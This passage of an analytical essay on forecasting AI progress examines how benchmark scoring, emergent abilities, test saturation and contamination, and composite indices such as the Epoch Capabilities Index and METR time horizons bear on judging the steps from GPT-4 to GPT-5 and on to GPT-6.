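Their forecast for RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, was too uncertain for the central estimate to be very informative. They expected a model to match the human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### How scoring hides progress

Part of the difficulty comes from how tests are scored. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the scoring of multiple-choice tests step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts with the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which is closely related to the loss. The scorer converts this into a probability, compares it with the probabilities of the other options, and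 marks the question as right if the correct option has the highest probability.

The correlation between compute and a model's score weakens as the log-probability of the right answer is converted into a mark of right or wrong. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the right answer's probability was compared only with those of the other options. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

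Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict from scale because it also depends on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 is right if it gives each of the others 0.2, but wrong if it puts the remaining 0.6 on one of them. A larger model may give more probability to both the correct answer and the most tempting mistake, and scaling laws for loss describe only the change for the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues add that fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong answers don't cancel out over many questions, because accuracy depends on which option is most probable on each question, not on the average probability.

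### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In Finnveden's plots, the GPT-3 models did not improve at arithmetic or unscrambling words until they reached a certain size, and then improved very fast. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many such cases and called them emergent abilities. If important abilities appear this way, they can't be predicted from the performance of smaller models, and a forecast of GPT-5 from GPT-4 could be badly wrong in either direction.

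Schaeffer and two colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2023, that the jump often comes from how researchers score answers. If an answer needs ten correct steps and earns no partial credit, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the answer 3% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A plot of completed answers therefore shows a jump even though accuracy at each step improved gradually.

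The number of models also matters, because a steep S-curve looks like a step when there are only five models spread over many orders of magnitude. Ruan and colleagues used dozens of models and found smooth curves on tasks that Wei's team had labelled emergent, including three-digit subtraction and answering questions in Persian. They could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where scores would start to rise sharply.

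This answers the claim that the abilities are unpredictable in principle. It doesn't help a forecaster much with a task on which every existing model scores zero. A customer who needs a correct sum also gains nothing from a model that gets nine digits out of ten right. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite work by Du and colleagues (2024) in which performance became predictable only once the loss fell below a certain threshold. OpenAI's admission that its loss figures don't correspond to particular tasks fits that view, since the company could not work out from a known loss which thresholds came next.

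### Full marks, leaked questions and better use of the same model

A benchmark stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that models have come close to full marks within months on tests designed to last for years. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Forecasters also learn little from such a test before models start to solve it, so this one was useful for about a year.

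Models can also score well because their training data contained the questions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 of the 500 problems, those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so the 87% that Pimpale's team forecast may have been more than a model could score without having seen the problems in training.

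Leaks can be hard to demonstrate. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for them in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Only models released afterwards could have trained on its questions. They compared 90 models' AIME scores with their scores on an older mathematics test that any of the models could have seen. The later models did slightly better on AIME than their older test scores predicted, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The study could also have missed a modest effect.

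Users can also get better performance from a model without further training. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent and got about 33%. The best public agent built on the same model got 62.2%. Its builders added instructions and checks suited to this benchmark and let the model use more computation on each problem. A plot of score against training compute would put both results at the same horizontal position.

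Some of these gains are predictable. Ruan and colleagues examined chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user shows the model worked examples so that it reasons step by step. They used its effect on weaker models to predict its effect on stronger ones, and found that it helped more as models improved. They could do this only because the technique already existed, whereas nobody in early 2023 could have fitted a curve to the reasoning models of late 2024.

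Ge and colleagues generalize this into an account of progress. They treat a model's performance as the strength of the base model multiplied by the gain from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. When one curve starts to level off and another takes over, the product can look like steady exponential growth. On this view, the trend continues only as long as researchers keep finding new techniques. They estimated that base models had passed their fastest growth by November 2024. That looked reasonable at the time, given OpenAI's flat loss curve, but the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 counts against it.

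### The best score a given amount of compute can buy

Zhang and colleagues asked how good a model developers can make with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than how well an average model will do. They used freely downloadable models, about 5,000 from public leaderboards and 2,400 that they tested themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should fall below.

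The curves were fitted to older models and checked against newer ones. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models that fell below the curve was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models repeatedly scored above the curve.

The contrast is sharpest for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the best attainable score at that size rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and part of that increase probably came from developers training models of the same size on more text. Better methods seem to have replaced scale more in mathematics than in factual knowledge. A forecaster predicting how GPT-5 would differ from GPT-4 would have needed to treat the two separately.

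These results are encouraging for people planning a model of ordinary size, but they don't test the kind of forecast needed for GPT-5. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked newer models only at levels of compute that older models had already reached. Their headline scores are for 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces a chosen formula with a small neural network that learns from other models' records how accuracy tends to develop during training. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. No single family of curves could capture all the tasks, because some improved steadily with scale, some levelled off and some got worse. The network needs the early part of a model's own record, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but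 it can't help an outsider predict a model two years away.

### Combining many benchmarks

If single tests are erratic and soon run out of room, a forecaster can join many of them into one long scale. Ho and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer program then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores together.

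Two models can be compared without taking all the same tests. If one has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, the medium test connects them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho's team set both using WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can use common sense to work out what pronouns refer to. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale.

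The capabilities of the leading models rose in nearly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the fit uses neither release dates nor compute. That yearly gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. After a year of such progress, a model that starts at 50% would reach 63% on a benchmark with α_b = 1 and 84% on one with α_b = 3.

Ho and colleagues extended the line by three years, which gave a further gain of about 1.65 units by October 2028. They compared their scale with METR's time horizons to make that gain easier to picture. An extra 0.55 units corresponds to a horizon about 7.6 times as long. They estimated that the leading models of October 2028 would have a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

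The forecast held up in its first year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes. At a growth rate of 7.6 times a year from August 2025, the time horizon would reach about 13 hours by spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring. Epoch AI's index was still rising by about 14 points a year in September 2026, close to Epoch's earlier estimate of 15.

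Extrapolating a straight line can still mislead. When Ho's team made a forecast as if it were September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, the result was slightly lower than what models achieved over the next year. Their data also suggest that progress almost doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That finding is tentative, because their method also detected a change in 38% of simulated cases where the speed was constant.

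One number also can't describe everything a model does. Claude models did better on programming, and worse on a test of recognising places from images, than their overall capability score implied. The benchmarks favour mathematics and reasoning, so a higher score may be weak evidence of progress in other kinds of work. The method probably also overestimates the difficulty of new, hard benchmarks, because hardly any model has scored well on them.

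Forecasts can also go wrong when they combine results from different tests. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models on METR's old and new sets of tasks. On a logarithmic scale, differences between the models' time horizons were about 1.2 times as large on the new set, so a tenfold gap on the old tasks would become a sixteenfold gap on the new ones. A forecaster who joined the two series without correcting for this could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

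Even on a perfect scale, a steady trend in capability over time would not establish a steady return on compute, because methods also improve. The efficiency estimates that Ho and colleagues made from their capability scale can be used to separate the two effects roughly. With methods held constant, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 100, or about 0.77 units. If compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes 2.9 years, during which the overall trend adds about 1.6 units. On these estimates, compute accounts for roughly half of the improvement and better methods for the rest.

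The compute share is uncertain because the three Llama model families behind the 0.168 figure give values from 0.55 to 0.92 units for the same increase. For any value in that range, a forecaster who attributed the whole difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to scale would have expected far too much from a hundred times more compute alone.

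## How large a step GPT-5 was

In spring 2024, Sam Altman told an audience at Stanford University that he could say with "a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4. In the same talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), he called GPT-4 the dumbest model that anyone there would ever have to use again. Scaling laws justify that degree of certainty only for predictions of a model's loss.

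Mira Murati's school-to-PhD comparison of 8 June 2024 included an easily missed qualification. Golec (2024) reported in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* that she expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks". Digital Trends presented her remarks as describing the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Dartmouth (2024), a student newspaper, argued that "PhD-level" apparently meant only a higher score on a test of 448 "Google-proof" multiple-choice questions.

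Altman was sometimes more careful. At the Aspen Ideas Festival he expected GPT-5 to be a big advance but added "We don't know yet", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says GPT-5 could be a "significant leap forward"*. He dropped that caution at the launch on 7 August 2025, where he compared the model to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", as Marcus quotes him in *GPT-5*. Altman also compared GPT-3 to a high school student, the level Murati had given GPT-4. OpenAI's leaders had compared GPT-3 to a toddler 14 months earlier, so these comparisons were never a good measure of the models' abilities.

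Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long argued that scale alone won't produce reliable AI, made a low-confidence forecast in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that the year might pass without a "GPT-5 level" model. He defined this as a huge advance in every area, as judged by community consensus. He thought models like o1 might instead become very good at tasks for which developers could generate good training data, but improve only slightly elsewhere. In a copy of Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, forecasters gave a 75% chance that a model meeting his definition would appear in 2025.

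Shortly before GPT-5 launched, Marcus predicted that it would be "a lot better than GPT-4" but would still make stupid errors, invent facts and reason unreliably. He was repeating, almost word for word, what he had predicted about GPT-4 in December 2022. His forecast therefore allowed for both a large improvement and a disappointment, and people who held either view of GPT-5 later found evidence for it.

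### The case that progress had stalled

Much of the press judged GPT-5 a disappointment. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, which disputes this verdict, collects headlines from New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times suggesting that AI was slowing down or had hit a wall. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) described an industry-wide shift from giant leaps to incremental gains. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, found the model slightly better than its predecessors for some uses and worse for others. Marcus reported that OpenAI's chance on Polymarket of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour.

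Some of the anger had little to do with the model's ability. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the only choice in ChatGPT without warning. The router, which decides which version of the model answers each request, also failed at launch. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the company then gave paying users their older models back. More than 4,000 people signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, which many of them preferred.

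Benchmark scores support the case for a slowdown independently of GPT-5's bad launch. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, the model scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o3-pro and xAI's Grok 4 had reached 147 in the previous two months, and a Google model had reached 145. Grok 4 also beat GPT-5 by 16% to 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and by 87% to 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. The Dartmouth suspected that "PhD-level" meant a score on such questions. By that measure GPT-5 was PhD-level, but so was Grok 4, which was released a month earlier.

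The pace of progress before the launch also gives sceptics some support. Epoch AI gave o1, released in December 2024, a score of 142.7. From o1 to GPT-5, the best score rose by about 11.5 points a year, compared with 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. The difference may be noise, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1's score alone is consistent with any rate from about 10 to 14 points a year.

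Benchmarks may also overstate how capable reasoning models are. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, points out that reinforcement learning works best on clearly specified tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that benchmarks favour the same tasks. A model can therefore improve more on tests than in ordinary work. Wildeford cites a mathematician, Daniel Litt, who noticed no real improvement in his own work, and found that GPT-5's writing got worse when it reasoned for longer.

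Marcus's objection was more fundamental. He accepted that GPT-5 might be a moderate improvement but argued that it still failed in the same ways as earlier models, for example by breaking the rules of chess. On this view, a higher average score is not enough, because users need a model they can rely on in unfamiliar situations. The objection is hard to test with the usual benchmarks. It concerns the kind of system GPT-5 was, so it would hold even if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 more than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

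### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

GPT-5 was a large step up from the GPT-4 of March 2023. This is the relevant comparison because the 2023 forecasts were about a successor to GPT-4.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | – | 125.8 | 150.0 |
| METR 50% time horizon, August 2025 figures | 9 seconds | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| METR 50% time horizon, January 2026 table | – | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes |
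| Composite benchmark cited by Obsolete | – | 25 | 69 |

In METR's January 2026 table, the tasks that GPT-5 completes half the time are 61 times as long as those GPT-4 does. METR corrected its method that March, which lowered the task lengths for recent models by up to 20%. Even if GPT-5's task length fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the ratio would be 49. In November 2026, Epoch AI's page on GPT-5 gave its task length as 3 hours 23 minutes, about 5% below the January figure.

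By the same measure, Epoch AI calculated from METR's figures at the time that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's and that GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second increase was smaller, but it also took OpenAI less time (28.8 months, compared with 33.6). The horizon doubled every 6.5 months over the first period and every 6.2 months over the second, so the pace was practically unchanged.

These figures are less precise than they look. Wildeford gives a range of 1 to 4.5 hours for the original estimate of GPT-5's horizon, so the increase over GPT-4 could have been anywhere from 12-fold to 54-fold. He had used the trend to forecast 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. GPT-5's result was roughly in line with METR's curve. However, the tasks are mostly in software, and few employers would hand over work to a system that fails half the time.

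The ECI covers more subjects but is harder to interpret. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, GPT-5's 24-point lead over GPT-4 would correspond to a 29-fold increase in time horizon, close to the 25-fold increase METR measured. Weaknesses in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index.

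The composite score is the weakest of these measures. Obsolete found a GPT-4 result for only one of the eight main tests in a recent composite, and that result came from a later version of the model. If this is the composite that gives GPT-4 a score of 25, the number must depend largely on estimates or on other tests. At least 136 newer models had outscored GPT-4 on it by the time GPT-5 came out, which is at least consistent with the direction of the ECI.

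Epoch AI also compared the two generational steps on individual benchmarks. For each step, it chose tests that were widely cited at the time and on which the older model had struggled, then measured the gain in percentage points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both improved dramatically on their predecessors. But choosing tests on which the older model did badly makes a large gain likely, and Epoch AI calls its approach naive. Because of missing data, Epoch AI also had to use versions of GPT-4 from June 2023 or April 2024 for three of the tests. These were probably better than the original, so GPT-5's true gain was probably larger.

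### Most of the gain came before the name

GPT-5 was a large improvement on GPT-4 but a small one on the models already on sale, because most of the gains had come from other models released in between. The next table splits the 24.2-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 among some of the models that raised the record.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the row above | Share of the whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
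| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 16.9 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 10% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 | 12% |

About seven-eighths of the gain therefore came before GPT-5. This share is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, but even at the bottom of that interval, more than 80% of the gain would have come before GPT-5.

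Wildeford thought, in hindsight, that OpenAI should have called o1 GPT-5, because it came closest to a paradigm change like GPT-3 and GPT-4. According to rumours he reports, the company considered giving the name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but decided that none was good enough. If o1 had been given the name, GPT-5 would have beaten Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading Anthropic model of 2024, by almost 13 points. With the same sequence of models, the public would have seen a much bigger jump about eight months earlier.

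OpenAI had chosen to release improvements gradually. Altman told the Stanford audience that "AI and surprise don't go well together" and that society needed time to adapt to each improvement. A company with this policy will rarely surprise people with a single release, however fast its models improve. Competition also makes single releases less surprising. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for roughly a year, while the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

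GPT-4, by contrast, had weak competition and an old predecessor. OpenAI had released GPT-3 almost three years earlier, and GPT-3.5, the version in the first ChatGPT, was built on technology that was already about a year old, according to Obsolete. Many people tried ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, got GPT-4 a few months later, and remembered the upgrade as a generational leap. Yet METR's time horizon rose about eightfold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, far less than between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

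How large a step GPT-5 seemed also depended on what people had used before. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users did not pay, so most of them had probably made little use of o3. GPT-5 was potentially a much larger step for them than for the specialists who reviewed it. But he believed that free accounts did not get the model's extended reasoning. If so, these users missed much of the improvement.

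Old benchmarks also made the step look smaller. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, gave Obsolete two tests on which GPT-5 had gained less over its predecessor than GPT-4 had. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, so even a perfect score from GPT-5 would have added only a third as many points. On HumanEval, the test of writing short programs, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

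Comparing odds instead of percentage points removes part of this ceiling effect. GPT-5 had about seven times GPT-4's odds of writing a correct program on HumanEval. The newer models gained less on MMLU. GPT-4 had about eight times GPT-3's odds of a correct answer, but o3, which scored 93%, had only about twice GPT-4's. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the difference. The smaller gain also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that better methods had replaced scale more in mathematics than in factual knowledge.

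Newer tests left more room for improvement. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, fixed 2.8% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, and GPT-5 fixed 65%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, while OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro. Starting from GPT-4o understates the gain in mathematics, because it was already better than the original GPT-4, but using GPT-5 Pro overstates it, because that was the most powerful version of GPT-5.

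### Capability without the expected compute

GPT-5 met many of the expectations people had of a successor to GPT-4, but OpenAI didn't build it with a hundredfold increase in training compute. There is fairly good evidence on whether GPT-5 was a generation better than GPT-4. But GPT-5 provides almost no evidence on whether a hundred times more pretraining would have produced such a model, because OpenAI didn't try this.

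Marcus nevertheless wrote that GPT-5 should make it "enormously clear" that the time had come to move on from the idea that scale alone could lead to human-level general intelligence. He would have had a strong argument if OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with 100 times GPT-4's compute and got the same model. But the company had probably used less compute than for GPT-4.5, so the disappointing result doesn't show what a much larger run would have achieved. Supporters of scaling face the same difficulty, because the 24 points of progress on the ECI don't show that scale was the cause.

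Epoch AI's trend data suggest how much of the progress depended on reasoning. Since September 2024, the best ECI score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among other models. If scores had risen by 6 points a year throughout the period between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the gain would have been about 14 points instead of 24. This estimate probably understates what larger base models could have done, since developers were by then putting much of their effort into reasoning, and nobody had trained a base model on the scale the original argument assumed.

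A fair test would compare two models with the same post-training, one with a hundred times more pretraining than the other. Wildeford had hoped that GPT-5 would provide a smaller version of this test by adding reasoning to GPT-4.5. He concluded from the speed of GPT-5's answers that OpenAI had used a smaller base model, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. He could not tell whether the company had wanted speed more than ability or GPT-4.5 had not helped enough to be worth using. The second explanation would have been a bad sign for scaling up pretraining.

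The launch did count against a different forecast, that reinforcement learning might bring extremely fast progress in 2025. Some people thought this because the o3 results OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 were far above expectations. Wildeford argued that if they were right, GPT-5 should have moved far ahead of its rivals, and it did not. He left his median forecast for human-level general AI at 2033.

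### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the ECI when OpenAI released it in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5. That gain is about 70% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it took less than half the time.

| Step | Time (months) | ECI gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 28.8 | 24.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 12.9 | 17 | 16 |

Progress sped up mostly before GPT-5, although the table makes the change appear to come after it. From about April 2024, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast as before, and Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The average for the first step therefore combines a slow period with a fast one. The later rate of 16 points a year is only slightly above the trend of 14 since September 2024, and a few points of error in either model's score would account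 for the difference.

By 22 November 2026 the best score on the index had reached 173, and GPT-5 had fallen from first place to 71st. From GPT-5 to that date, the best score rose by about 18 points a year. This is weak evidence of another acceleration, because choosing a date soon after a new record tends to exaggerate a trend, and Epoch AI's scores shift slightly whenever it adds new results. METR's time horizons can't show whether progress sped up again, because the highest value on Epoch AI's page was 17 hours 25 minutes, and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

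GPT-6 Astra looked like a small step for the same reason that GPT-5 had. At launch it only matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the combined index of Artificial Analysis (2026), though it cost about 40% as much per task. Its clearest advance was over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't know the right one, where the rate fell from 92% to 51%.

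GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 62 on a newer version of the same index, five points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Fable 5.2, Mynavi News reported. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims gains of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work, each at less than a third of its predecessor's cost. The two Astra releases were 75 days apart. If the ECI keeps rising at 16 points a year, a flagship released 75 days after its predecessor will score about three points higher, roughly GPT-5's gain over o3.
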